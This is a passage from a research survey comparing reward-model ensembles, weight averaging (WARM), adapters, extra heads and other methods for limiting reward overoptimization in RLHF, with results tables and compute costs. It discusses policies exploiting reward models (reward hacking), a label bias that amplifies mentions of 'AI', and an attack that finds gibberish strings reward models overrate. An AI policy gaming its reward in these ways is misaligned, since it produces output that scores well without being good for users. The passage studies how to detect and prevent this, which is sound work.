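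To compare the methods, they gave each response an interval, $r \pm \beta u$, and counted a prediction as confident if the intervals of the two responses did not overlap. Let $T$ and $F$ be the numbers of correct and wrong predictions, and $C_T$ and $C_F$ the numbers of those that are confident. The ranking score is

$$\mathrm{RS}_\alpha = \frac{C_T}{T+\alpha F} - \frac{C_F}{F+\alpha T},$$

with $\alpha = 0.2$ in the main results. It rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident mistakes. The examples below use invented counts for 100 pairs.

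| Model | Correct and confident | Wrong and confident | Score, α = 0.2 | Score, α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 40 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Bold | 60 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Always confident, 80% accurate | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Always confident, 90% accurate | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 | **0.62** | 0 |

The last model has no useful uncertainty estimate, but it gets the highest score at $\alpha = 0.2$ because it is more accurate. A high ranking score therefore doesn't prove that a method's uncertainty estimates identify its errors. With $\alpha = 0$, the score depends only on how confidence differs between correct and wrong predictions, which is closer to what matters for conservative scoring.

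The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings but did worse than the small heads on UltraFeedback, the smallest of the three training datasets. The starting model and its size mattered more than the choice of method. Both the Bayesian head and the small heads did well when training started from Skywork models and poorly when it started from plain Qwen3, where adapters and dropout did better. Skywork models were also more accurate, so part of their advantage in the ranking score is unrelated to uncertainty.

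Larger models brought diminishing returns. Their accuracy rose or levelled off, but their confident mistakes declined only slowly, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. The four methods were about equally well calibrated. The intervals passed a separate calibration test in most cases, but a method can do well on that test by making its intervals wide, because the test counts an error only when the true frequency falls outside the interval. The calibration of the intervals suddenly became much worse for the small heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

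In a smaller comparison, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) likewise found that ensembles and dropout usually helped identify reliable reward predictions, but not consistently across three datasets. The paper's own method, which calibrates its uncertainty estimates, did best.

*RewardUQ* left out policy optimization to judge the uncertainty estimates without the randomness of PPO. That is reasonable for a first comparison, but RewardBench contains no responses from a policy optimized against the reward model being tested. In Zhai and colleagues' experiments, disagreement among plain adapters stopped separating good responses from bad ones only after the policy had moved far from its starting point, which a fixed benchmark would not have revealed.

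### Can one reward model estimate its own uncertainty?

The good results of the Bayesian linear head support a rival view, that a developer may not need several members at all. The method treats the head's weights as unknown and works out how precisely the training pairs determine them. A formula then gives about how much a large number of heads would disagree if their weights were drawn at random from the plausible ones, so one calculation replaces a large ensemble of heads. Unlike training several heads, this calculation gives the same answer every time.

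The full formula gives each training pair a weight of $\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))$, where $m$ is the gap between the two scores. The weight is 0.25 when the scores are equal and about 0.05 when they differ by 3 points. *RewardUQ* leaves out the weights to save computation. The uncertainty then depends only on the features of the training pairs, so swapping every label would not change it. This uncertainty measures how unfamiliar a response is, and a familiar kind of response can still receive a wrong score.

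A single head also has a version of the offset problem. If a feature has the same value for every response, it cancels within each training pair, so the data don't determine its weight. The formula then includes that weight's uncertainty for every response, even though the weight cannot affect any ranking. Applying the formula to the difference between two responses' features avoids this.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) uses one learned reward model to calculate confidence intervals for the difference in reward between two answers. In one example, the interval runs from −1.138 to 1.183, which includes zero, so it is unclear which answer is better. In another, it runs from 0.384 to 2.708, which indicates a clear preference. The paper also uses this uncertainty to adjust best-of-n selection among 128 answers.

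### Pessimistic best-of-n

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, estimate unfamiliarity in a different way. They train a second, smaller network to predict the internal features that the reward model computes for a response. The training responses come from the policy itself and need no labels. On typical responses the prediction is accurate, and on unusual ones it tends to be worse, so the prediction error can serve as a penalty:

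$$r_{\text{pess}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(x,y) - T(x,y)\rVert^2$$

Here $T$ stands for the reward model's features after its tenth layer and $P$ for the smaller network's prediction of them. The idea reverses a technique from reinforcement learning that rewards an agent for reaching states it cannot predict, to make it explore. (In the experiments, $\lambda = 1$ means using the penalty alone, so $\lambda$ works as a mixing weight and not exactly as the formula implies.)

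The policy was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and the true reward was whether its final answer was correct. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They tested it on new GSM8K problems, the harder mathematics problems in MATH-500 and the varied reasoning tasks in BigBench-Hard. The table gives the best accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

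| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 17.3%, then 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | **82.6%, then 81.1%** | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, then 80.3% | **13.6%, then 11.9%** | **22.9%, then 22.1%** |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two benchmarks, ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer gave the best results. This is evidence for the penalty, but it also shows that this reward model was close to useless on those tasks, so the penalty may help less with a better reward model.

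Part of the benefit also seems to come from penalizing answers in the wrong format. The instructions required the final answer in a set form, and the reward model often ranked long answers that ignored it higher. In one case, it ranked a wrong answer without the required ending first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. A policy that pads its answers but keeps the correct format might not trigger the penalty, especially if the typical responses used for training were already padded.

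Accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 was 81.0% when the predictor had to match the reward model's features, but 74.9% at the same penalty strength when it had to match those of a random network. Larger predictors cut the prediction error on the training task by about half but selected slightly worse answers, apparently because they also predicted the features of unusual responses well.

Yu and colleagues compared their method with three other forms of best-of-n that limit or soften the selection, but never with an ensemble. They dismiss ensembles as impractical because each reward model takes a lot of compute to train. That objection applies to full ensembles, but much less to adapters and hardly at all to extra heads on an existing backbone. Testing the penalty against a multi-head model with recentred scores would have taken little compute, and would have shown whether disagreement between members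 adds anything to a plain measure of unfamiliarity. The penalty could also give a weight-averaged model the warning signal it lacks, since the penalty needs only one set of features.

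## Do the substitutes prevent overoptimization when others test them?

Most of the evidence for the substitutes comes from the papers that proposed them. Several later papers provide an outside check by using WARM or a multi-head model as a baseline, though none of them tests adapters. Each of these papers also proposes its own method, and researchers have more reason to tune their own method than its rivals, so comparisons between two baselines are more trustworthy than comparisons between a baseline and the new method.

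### Several heads against a full ensemble

In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared a full ensemble of five reward models with BRME, the multi-head design of Yan and colleagues. They trained the reward models on four public preference datasets, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The policy was Qwen2.5-3B, trained with PPO on prompts from Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. GPT-4o-mini judged how often the policy's answers beat GPT-4o's.

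The paper's own method, PURM, is a single reward model that predicts a mean and standard deviation for each reward. It penalizes responses whose predicted reward ranges overlap heavily with those of other responses.

| Reward | Step with the best win rate | Best win rate |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 640 | 49.1% |
| Full ensemble, mean | 896 | 47.0% |
| Full ensemble, minimum | 896 | 50.3% |
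| Full ensemble, variance penalty | 896 | 47.8% |
| BRME | 832 | 40.7% |
| PURM | 960 | 54.7% |

BRME peaked 64 steps before the full ensemble and 6 to 10 points lower. The difference in quality matters more than the difference in timing, which is small and may be a single checkpoint, since every step in the table is a multiple of 64. BRME kept improving for 192 steps longer than the single reward model, but its best policy was 8.4 points worse. A late peak is not a benefit in itself, because a policy that learns slowly from a poor reward also peaks late.

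The full ensemble did not raise the peak much either. Minimum scoring gained 1.2 points over one reward model, and the other two rules fell below it. A developer who can measure true quality and stop at the best checkpoint would have gained almost nothing from the four extra reward models. They did delay the fall in quality by 256 steps, which would help a developer who cannot measure it.

BRME was the least accurate of these reward models before any policy trained on it. It scored 81.4% on RewardBench, compared with 82.9% for a single reward model and 84.8% for the ensemble's mean. Its second training stage, in which the heads imitate an earlier reward model, may explain this. The result is therefore stronger evidence against BRME than against multi-head models in general, and no study covered here tests the simpler design of Ahmed and colleagues in this way.

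PURM's lead deserves some caution. Sun, Cheng and colleagues tried several penalty weights for PURM but kept the ensemble's variance penalty at 0.5, the value from earlier work. PURM's weight mattered a great deal, since 10 worked best and at 50 the policy failed to learn a stable strategy. The table also gives only one figure per method, without error bars.

They also checked whether each method's uncertainty rises on unfamiliar material, using mathematics, legal questions, and Chinese and Japanese text. PURM's uncertainty rose, but the full ensemble and BRME were about as uncertain on this material as on ordinary chat. They measured the ensemble's uncertainty as the standard deviation of its five raw scores. Their formulas do not recentre those scores, so arbitrary offsets may have hidden real disagreement. For BRME they used the standard deviations that the heads predict, which do not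 measure how accurate a head is.

### Weight averaging against full ensembles

*UMM-RM* includes a small test of WARM and full ensembles alongside its own method, which merges subnetworks inside one reward model. The reward models used TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters. The full ensemble had four members trained with different random seeds, and WARM averaged the weights of three models trained with different learning rates. PPO ran for 3,000 steps with a KL coefficient of 0.01, and a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model supplied the gold reward. UMM-RM generally reached a higher gold reward than either WARM or the ensemble when it used four or six active experts. The paper does not report figures comparing WARM with the ensemble.

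It does give win rates against the ensembles, with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge, and mean scoring did best of the three rules. The version with four experts won 11.8% of comparisons against mean scoring and lost 17.1%, but it won 27.0% against minimum scoring and lost 9.6%. Coste and colleagues had found the opposite order under PPO with noisy labels. The gold model in this test was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it would probably reward many of the faults they picked up from those labels.

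The InfoRM papers tested larger models. *InfoRM* (2024) proposed a reward model that compresses its features and is meant to discard whatever does not help predict the preference label. This model beat both full ensembles and WARM, and adding the compression to either one improved the results. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) repeated the comparison on four language models. All the reward models were trained on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, the policies were trained with PPO, and GPT-4 judged pairs of answers in both orders.

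The next table shows how often the InfoRM policy beat each rival, averaged over four sets of test prompts. A lower number means a stronger rival.

| Rival | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 60.6% | 70.8% | 71.2% | 56.6% |
| One reward model with KL penalty | 46.0% | 52.3% | 42.0% | 42.2% |
| Full ensemble, mean | 51.2% | 43.8% | 42.6% | 47.6% |
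| Full ensemble, minimum | 45.4% | 55.4% | 49.3% | 45.0% |
| Full ensemble, variance penalty | 49.2% | 50.7% | 49.0% | 49.5% |
| WARM | 56.4% | 59.2% | 57.3% | 55.5% |

In all 16 combinations of language model and test set, InfoRM won more often against WARM than against any full ensemble. In 13 of them, it won less often against WARM than against a single reward model. Across all 16, InfoRM won 64.8% of comparisons against a single reward model, 57.1% against WARM and 46.3% against the mean of a full ensemble. By this measure, weight averaging delivered about two-fifths of the ensemble's improvement over a single reward model. The estimate is rough because WARM and the ensembles were never compared directly, and a policy that does badly against one opponent can still do well against another.

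These numbers would otherwise be a strong argument against WARM, but a closely related paper with the same first author contradicts them. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares five-member ensembles with a six-member WARM on Llama 3 8B. This paper promotes a different method, EPPO, which changes PPO and leaves the reward model alone. EPPO penalizes the policy when its last layer shrinks or amplifies the signal passing through it by a different amount than the starting model's last layer does.

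EPPO won 52.3% of comparisons against WARM, averaged over three sets of dialogue prompts and one of Reddit summaries. It won 53.0% against both minimum scoring and the variance penalty, and 59.8% against the mean. WARM therefore did about as well against EPPO as the two conservative ensembles, and better than mean scoring on all four test sets. In the InfoRM paper, which used the same base model and three of the same test sets, WARM did worse than mean scoring every time. The different opponents and training settings may explain the reversal, but neither paper shows which does. WARM usually improves on a single reward model when there is no KL penalty, but whether it matches a full ensemble seems to depend on details that nobody has identified.

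### A KL penalty and a rescaled reward did as well

In both papers, one reward model with an ordinary KL penalty was about as strong a rival as a full ensemble, though neither paper discusses this result. InfoRM averaged 45.6% against the single model, slightly less than against the best ensemble rule. EPPO scored 53.3% against the single model, which did as well as WARM and the conservative ensembles. Miao and colleagues had tried five values of the KL coefficient and chosen the one that gave the best result.

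The average in the InfoRM paper obscures a trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness. The policy with the KL penalty did very well on prompts that test harmlessness, where InfoRM beat it only 25% to 38% of the time, but InfoRM beat it 62% to 71% of the time on prompts that test helpfulness. The penalty seems to have prevented one kind of damage while also limiting how much the policy could improve.

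The ensemble and WARM runs apparently omitted the KL penalty, since the paper lists it as a separate baseline. That puts them at a disadvantage, because Coste and colleagues needed a small KL penalty to eliminate overoptimization under PPO, and Ramé and colleagues used one in all their reinforcement learning runs. It would be more useful to developers to compare the reward models with the best KL coefficient for each.

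Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, give the clearest example of WARM preventing a collapse. They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one epoch on the UltraFeedback dataset, with a KL coefficient of 0.005. For WARM, they averaged the weights of five reward models trained with different seeds and slightly different learning rates. DeepSeek-V3 judged the policy's answers against the starting model's, and the win rates below correct for its preference for long answers.

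| Reward | Win rate against the starting model | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Same, standardized by running mean and deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 |
| WARM, five members | 60.7% | 1,073 |
| One reward model, rescaled to between 0 and 1 | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| PAR (the new method) | 70.8% | 1,207 |

Training against a single reward model ruined the policy, while training with WARM improved it. Rescaling the single reward model's scores by the lowest and highest seen so far worked better than WARM, and it takes one line of arithmetic. PAR, which is almost as simple, subtracts the score of a reference answer and passes the difference through the sigmoid function, so the reward can't exceed 1.

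Fu and colleagues argue that very large rewards destabilize the critic, the network that PPO uses to predict future reward. They found that capping the reward, or raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1, also reduced the damage. This suggests that some of WARM's protection could come from weaker optimization pressure rather than more accurate scores, if averaging weights makes scores less spread out. The best policy under a KL penalty depends on the reward divided by the coefficient, so halving every score has the same effect as doubling the coefficient. Fu and colleagues did not test a full ensemble or put WARM's scores on the same scale as the single model's, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of weaker pressure from that of more accurate scores.

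### When the labels favour a bias

*Alignment Tampering* describes an experiment in which the preference data is at fault. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B so that, when a prompt contained the phrase "can you", about half its responses were helpful and kept mentioning the word "AI", while the rest were poor or harmful and did not mention it. GPT-4.1 then ranked four responses to each of 5,120 prompts by quality, and the best and worst responses to each prompt became a training pair.

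In 41.2% of the pairs, only the preferred response contained "AI", while in 0.1% only the rejected one did. Yet when two responses had similar content, the judge, GPT-4.1, chose the one without the word 79.4% of the time. A survey of human annotators gave a similar imbalance, 36.1% to 1.3%. Every label was reasonable, but the labels recorded only which response was better, not why, so training on these pairs could not teach a reward model to reward helpfulness rather than the word.

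The researchers ran PPO with WARM, InfoRM and RRM. RRM adds training pairs with responses to other prompts so that irrelevant habits stop predicting the label. At the start, 19% of the policy's responses contained "AI".

| Reward model | Highest share of responses with "AI" | Win rate against the starting policy | Preferred the "AI" version of matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| WARM | 100% | above 90% | 96.8% |
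| InfoRM | 59% | 64% | 87.0% |
| RRM | 67% | 70% | 62.6% |

Bias and quality both rose fastest with WARM. The two were linked in the data, so a reward model that pushed the policy further toward quality also pushed it further toward the bias. InfoRM and RRM slowed both. In best-of-n selection, with n up to 16, the three reward models behaved almost identically, and all scored the biased responses higher.

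The last column comes from 1,000 pairs in which GPT-4.1-mini wrote similar answers with and without the word. An ordinary reward model preferred the "AI" version in 76.9% of them, so WARM made the preference more consistent. On average, the ordinary model scored the "AI" version 0.61 points higher and WARM scored it 0.64 points higher, but the standard deviation of all scores was 1.68 for the ordinary model and only 0.97 for WARM. Averaging had apparently removed much of the variation between fine-tuning runs but kept the preference they shared, so that preference decided more of the pairs. This fits the earlier argument that squaring a feature's probability favours whatever all the runs have learned. The smaller standard deviation is also direct evidence that averaging weights can shrink the scale of the reward.

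The experiments did not include a full ensemble. It would probably have failed too, because none of the three scoring rules removes a preference that all the members share. Averaging scores also cancels differences between runs, so the ensemble's preference might have become more consistent in the same way WARM's did.

### Which errors a full ensemble would have caught

A full ensemble handles errors from variation between fine-tuning runs better than it handles other errors. In the tests by Sun, Cheng and colleagues, *UMM-RM* and the two related papers, the ensemble members shared a pretrained model and preference data, so any advantage over a single reward model had to come from differences between runs. In the InfoRM paper, that advantage was large and WARM achieved part of it. In the EPPO paper, WARM did about as well as the ensembles. For this kind of error, a full ensemble is a safe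 choice, and weight averaging is a plausible alternative that needs less compute.

Gaps in the shared backbone are harder to find in these results because no test included separately pretrained members, which a full ensemble would need to catch them. Such members would have helped only if they didn't overrate the same responses as the other reward models.

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to find meaningless strings that two leading reward models, one based on Llama and one on Qwen, scored above answers from GPT-5. The attacks targeted each model separately, so the results do not show whether the same string would fool both. The paper also describes an earlier attack, Adv-RM, that searches for readable text which one reward model scores highly and others do not. An ensemble could catch such text, but because Adv-RM looks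 for disagreement, it cannot show how common disagreement is.

Faults in the preference data are the clearest case in which a full ensemble would not have helped, even with separate pretraining. *Alignment Tampering* reports a test on two clean models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, whose own answers did not link "AI" with quality. Each was used to initialize a reward model, which was trained on the biased pairs, and then a policy. At the checkpoint with the best win rate, the share of responses with "AI" had risen from 10.0% to 21.4% for Qwen and from 11.0% to 15.0% for Llama. The effect appeared with both models but was smaller than with the original policy. In a related best-of-n test, an otherwise ordinary dataset with only 5% biased pairs was enough to amplify the bias.

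Outside reward models did not solve the problem either. Four strong public ones, with different training data and base models from more than one developer, scored the version without "AI" higher in 70% to 87% of the matched pairs. But using them to select among the original policy's responses still increased the share with "AI", because the responses that contained it were better in quality. All four models gave those responses higher scores on average, so combining the four would hardly have changed the outcome.

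New labels did reduce the bias. The researchers repeatedly collected preferences on the latest policy's responses, added them to the data and trained again from the original policy. By the fifth round, the share of pairs in which only the preferred response contained "AI" had fallen from 41.2% to 16.9%, mostly because both responses now contained it. The bias then grew much more slowly during PPO, but the win rate also improved more slowly.

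## What each method costs and what else the budget could buy

In that experiment, new labels reduced a bias that weight averaging had left in place. Labels and ensemble members come out of the same budget, so a developer has to know how much each substitute saves and what else the money for a full ensemble could buy.

### Training runs, memory and scoring passes

Zhang and colleagues compare ensembles by the number of parameters a developer has to train and load. Let $M$ be the number of parameters in the backbone, $L$ the number in one scoring layer, $A$ the number in one adapter, and $k$ the number of members. Then the totals are

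$$\underbrace{k(M+L)}_{\text{full ensemble}}, \qquad \underbrace{M+kL+kA}_{\text{adapters}}, \qquad \underbrace{M+kL}_{\text{heads}}.$$

Weight averaging, which they did not test, ends with $M+L$ parameters, the same as one ordinary reward model.

Take a 7-billion-parameter backbone with 32 layers, each 4,096 wide. At 16 bits, a parameter takes 2 bytes, so the backbone takes 14 GB and five full members take 70 GB. (The memory figures in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) follow the same rule, with 24 GB for a 12-billion-parameter model and 54 GB for one with 27 billion.)

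Suppose each adapter has rank 16 and changes only the query and value matrices in each layer's attention mechanism. Each matrix then needs 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 new parameters. With 64 matrices, one adapter has 8.4 million parameters, and five have about 42 million, which take up 84 MB. Five heads have 5 × 4,096 = 20,480 parameters, which take up 41 KB.

| Method, five members | Training runs | Memory for scoring | Backbone passes per response |
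|---|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble | 5 full | 70 GB | 5 |
| Weight averaging | 5 full | 14 GB | 1 |
| Adapters | 5 adapter runs, often after 1 full run | 14.1 GB | 5 |
| Heads | 1 full | 14 GB | 1 |

Larger adapters would barely change the numbers in the table. The reward models in *RGDT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of decisions that have to follow rules, use rank-16 adapters on the feed-forward matrices as well as the attention matrices. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, an adapter like that would have about 40 million parameters, so five would add about 400 MB.

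Weight averaging saves memory and scoring passes, but the developer still has to train every member. Sometimes this takes no extra training runs. Ramé and colleagues vary the settings between members as in a grid search, so a developer who already planned to try five combinations of settings will have five members to average.

Adapters, by contrast, save memory but need as many passes as a full ensemble. They also save less training computation than their size suggests. One adapter in the example has 0.12% as many parameters as the backbone, but every training step still runs through the whole backbone in both directions. As a rule of thumb, full training takes about six operations per parameter for each token: two for the forward pass, two to carry the error signal back through the layers and two to calculate the weight updates. Freezing the backbone removes only the last two. Five adapter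 runs therefore take about as much computation as 3.3 full runs on the same data, not counting the full run that Zhang and colleagues used to prepare the backbone.

The saving in training memory is much larger. A common setup with the Adam optimizer needs about 16 bytes per trained parameter, or 112 GB for the full model. Training an adapter takes 14 GB for the frozen backbone and little more than 0.1 GB for the adapter. Both totals exclude the intermediate results that the network stores during a training step.

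A developer could also reduce the passes by placing adapters only in the upper layers, since the lower layers would then compute the same features for every member. With adapters in the last 8 of 32 layers, five members would need

$$\frac{24}{32} + 5\times\frac{8}{32} = 2$$

passes' worth of computation instead of five. But the members would share more of their features, and probably more of their errors.

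Only heads save on training runs, memory and scoring passes alike.

### The reward model's share of a PPO run

A full ensemble of five reward models takes five times as much computation as a single one, but the reward model is only one part of PPO. Suppose the policy, the critic, the starting model and every reward model have 7 billion parameters each, and one forward pass over a response counts as one unit of computation.

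| Step | Units |
|---|---|
| Policy writes the response | 1 |
| Starting model scores it for the KL penalty | 1 |
| Critic predicts the reward | 1 |
| Reward model scores it | 1 |
| Policy trains on it once | 3 |
| Critic trains on it once | 3 |

The total is 10 units with one reward model and 14 with five, an increase of 40%. If PPO trains on each batch four times, the total rises from 28 units to 32, or 14%. The increase is probably smaller in practice, because a policy generates one token at a time and so uses the hardware less efficiently than a reward model, which processes the whole response at once.

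The same goes for memory. Training the policy and the critic takes 224 GB at 16 bytes per parameter, and the starting model and one reward model bring the total to 252 GB. Four more reward models add 56 GB, or 22%. Some developers don't have memory to spare, and Zhang and colleagues ran out with only three members. Best-of-n selection is different because it involves no training. Writing a response and scoring it with one reward model takes 2 units, and writing it and scoring it with five takes 6, so the number of operations triples.

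Storing the weights at lower precision can also fit a full ensemble into memory. In Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), a 31-billion-parameter model shrinks from 64 GB to 19.2 GB at about 4 bits per parameter. At that ratio, five 7-billion-parameter members would take 21 GB instead of 70. The ensemble would still need the same number of forward passes, and a developer would have to check that the rounding does not introduce new errors that the policy could exploit.

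### One larger reward model

For the memory and scoring computation of five 7-billion-parameter members, a developer could run a single reward model with 35 billion parameters. Whether a larger network can replace an ensemble is the subject of a study of image classifiers by Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* They compared an ensemble of four small networks with one wider network that performed equally well. Both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on ordinary test images and 0.210 on a newly collected set. (The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better.)

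The ensemble and the wider network also tended to improve on the same images. Abe and colleagues measured how much each gained over one small network on each image. The gains correlated at 0.81 on the ordinary images and 0.76 on the new ones, about as high as between two equally good ensembles.

This matters for the value of disagreement, because with the Brier score,

$$\text{members' average error} - \text{ensemble's error} = \text{variance of the members' predictions}.$$

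Suppose two ensemble members give the right one of two answers probabilities of 90% and 50%. Their squared errors, summed over both answers, are 0.02 and 0.50, which average 0.26. Averaging their predictions gives the right answer a probability of 70%, for an error of 0.18. The reduction of 0.08 equals the variance of the predictions, summed over both answers. Disagreement between members therefore measures how much averaging helps. A larger network seems to provide much the same benefit.

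Abe and colleagues also found that ensemble members disagreed more on unfamiliar images, as expected. But the difference nearly vanished when they compared images on which the individual members were equally uncertain, so disagreement added little to what a single network's probabilities already showed. Ensembles of different architectures were also only about as accurate on unfamiliar images as a single network with the same accuracy on familiar ones.

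The argument applies only in part to reward models. An image classifier gives a probability for every possible answer, so a single network can indicate uncertainty. An ordinary reward model gives each response a single score with no measure of uncertainty, and making the model larger does not add one. Policy training also searches for responses that the reward model overrates, whereas nobody was searching for images that the classifiers got wrong. Abe and colleagues also matched their networks on performance, not on parameters or computation. They note that training one network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward, and that the choice may depend on the budget for parameters or computation.

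Eisenstein and colleagues reported win rates for best-of-n selection that allow a rough comparison between reward model ensembles and larger single models, although they did not design their study for it. An ensemble of five 220-million-parameter models has 1.1 billion parameters in total, more than a single 770-million-parameter model. Five 770-million-parameter models have 3.85 billion, more than a single 3-billion-parameter model.

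| Task | Ensemble | Shared pretraining | Separate pretraining | One larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 5 × 220M | 70.0% | 72.1% | **79.2%** (770M) |
| Reddit summaries | 5 × 770M | 81.4% | 85.0% | **85.3%** (3B) |
| Dialogue | 5 × 220M | 74.1% | 75.2% | **75.9%** (770M) |
| Dialogue | 5 × 770M | 77.6% | **79.2%** | 77.9% (3B) |

The larger model beat the ensemble with shared pretraining in every row, even though the ensemble had more parameters. Only the ensemble with separate pretraining beat the larger model, and it did so once. This is fairly strong evidence that a developer who has the budget for a larger reward model should try that before adding ensemble members from the same base. However, the test used at most 64 responses per prompt, so it shows which reward model picks better answers under mild optimization pressure, not which would delay a collapse in PPO.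 Gao and colleagues found that policies still overoptimized against their larger reward models.

A developer can also combine a larger reward model with an ensemble. Ramé and colleagues argue that full ensembles fit badly with the trend toward larger reward models, because every member adds another full-sized model to train, store and run. Putting several heads on one model avoids this. A 35-billion-parameter model with five heads takes about as much computation and storage as five separate 7-billion-parameter models. Weight averaging avoids the extra computation only at scoring time, since fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model five times takes about 25 times the computation of fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model once.

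### More members or better labels

Adding members brings diminishing returns even when their errors cancel. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that for a good ensemble, meaning one whose shortfall disappears as it grows, the policy's gold reward approaches the best achievable at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of members. Halving the guaranteed gap therefore takes four times as many members. In the earlier example, going from 5 to 20 full members would raise memory from 70 GB to 280 GB.

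Adding more labels of the same kind also helps little once a dataset is large. At the growth rate that Aouad and colleagues measured, doubling a dataset from 100,000 comparisons to 200,000 would raise the peak gain in gold reward by only 3%.

Cleaner labels look like a better use of the budget. In the WARM experiments, wrong labels lowered accuracy on unfamiliar summaries by about five percentage points, and averaging weights instead of scores recovered less than one. Few developers could recover all five, though, because they would first have to find the wrong labels.

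Fresh labels address distribution shift most directly because the reward model then trains on the policy's current responses. Ramé and colleagues accept that this makes a reward model more reliable, but object that it requires annotators and computation throughout training. But the gain can be large. In experiments by Sun, Guo and colleagues, grading responses chosen at random rather than by disagreement produced more than half of the improvement over ordinary PPO.

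That weakens one argument for using an ensemble, which is that disagreement among its members shows where to spend the labelling budget. Gleave and Irving's negative result, which Afrin and Shihab also cite, weakens the argument further.

Weight averaging may combine well with new labels. Ramé and colleagues suggest averaging reward models trained on different datasets, or on labels from different groups of people, and expect the method to work when preferences change over time. A developer could fine-tune one more reward model on each round of labels and add it to the average without slowing down scoring, though Ramé and colleagues did not test this.

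Buying more varied evaluators is less certain to help. The combined reward that failed in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* came from four language models by four developers: a copy of the Qwen model being trained, and frozen models from Meta, Hugging Face and Mistral. A program that checks the answers to the mathematics problems would have cost less than any of them, though no such check exists for tone or helpfulness. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says that every prompt in the reinforcement learning data for Mellum 2, a language model, had an unambiguous automatic check, so its developers did not need a reward model, whose noise might have dominated the training signal.

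### What laboratories report using

Of the substitutes, weight averaging has the clearest record of use in large models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports in one sentence that Meta averaged both reward models and language models from experiments with different versions of the data or different settings. Using different data versions should make the averaged models more varied than those in WARM, which share a dataset, but Meta gives no results for the averaging.

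Google DeepMind used a single reward model for its first Gemma models. *Gemma* (2024) reports that the developers also had a stronger model compare the policy's answers with those of baseline models, partly to limit reward hacking. A judge like this can be much larger than a reward model because it only has to grade occasional samples.

By 2025 Google DeepMind had adopted WARM, which its own researchers developed. The reinforcement learning for Gemma 3, a family of models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, used an improved version of WARM that averaged the weights of reward models trained on human feedback. It also used rewards from running code and from checking answers to mathematics problems. Google DeepMind does not say how many reward models it averaged or how the improved version differs from the original.

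This adoption shows that weight averaging is practical at the scale of a released model, but not that it matches a full ensemble, because neither company published that comparison. Gemma 3 27B scored 118 points higher than Gemma 2 27B on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous answers, but Google DeepMind had also changed much else, including the training data and the way the model learned from a larger one. Google DeepMind describes the post-training of Gemma 4, released in 2026, as similar to Gemma 3's with an added thinking mode, and does not mention which reward models it used.
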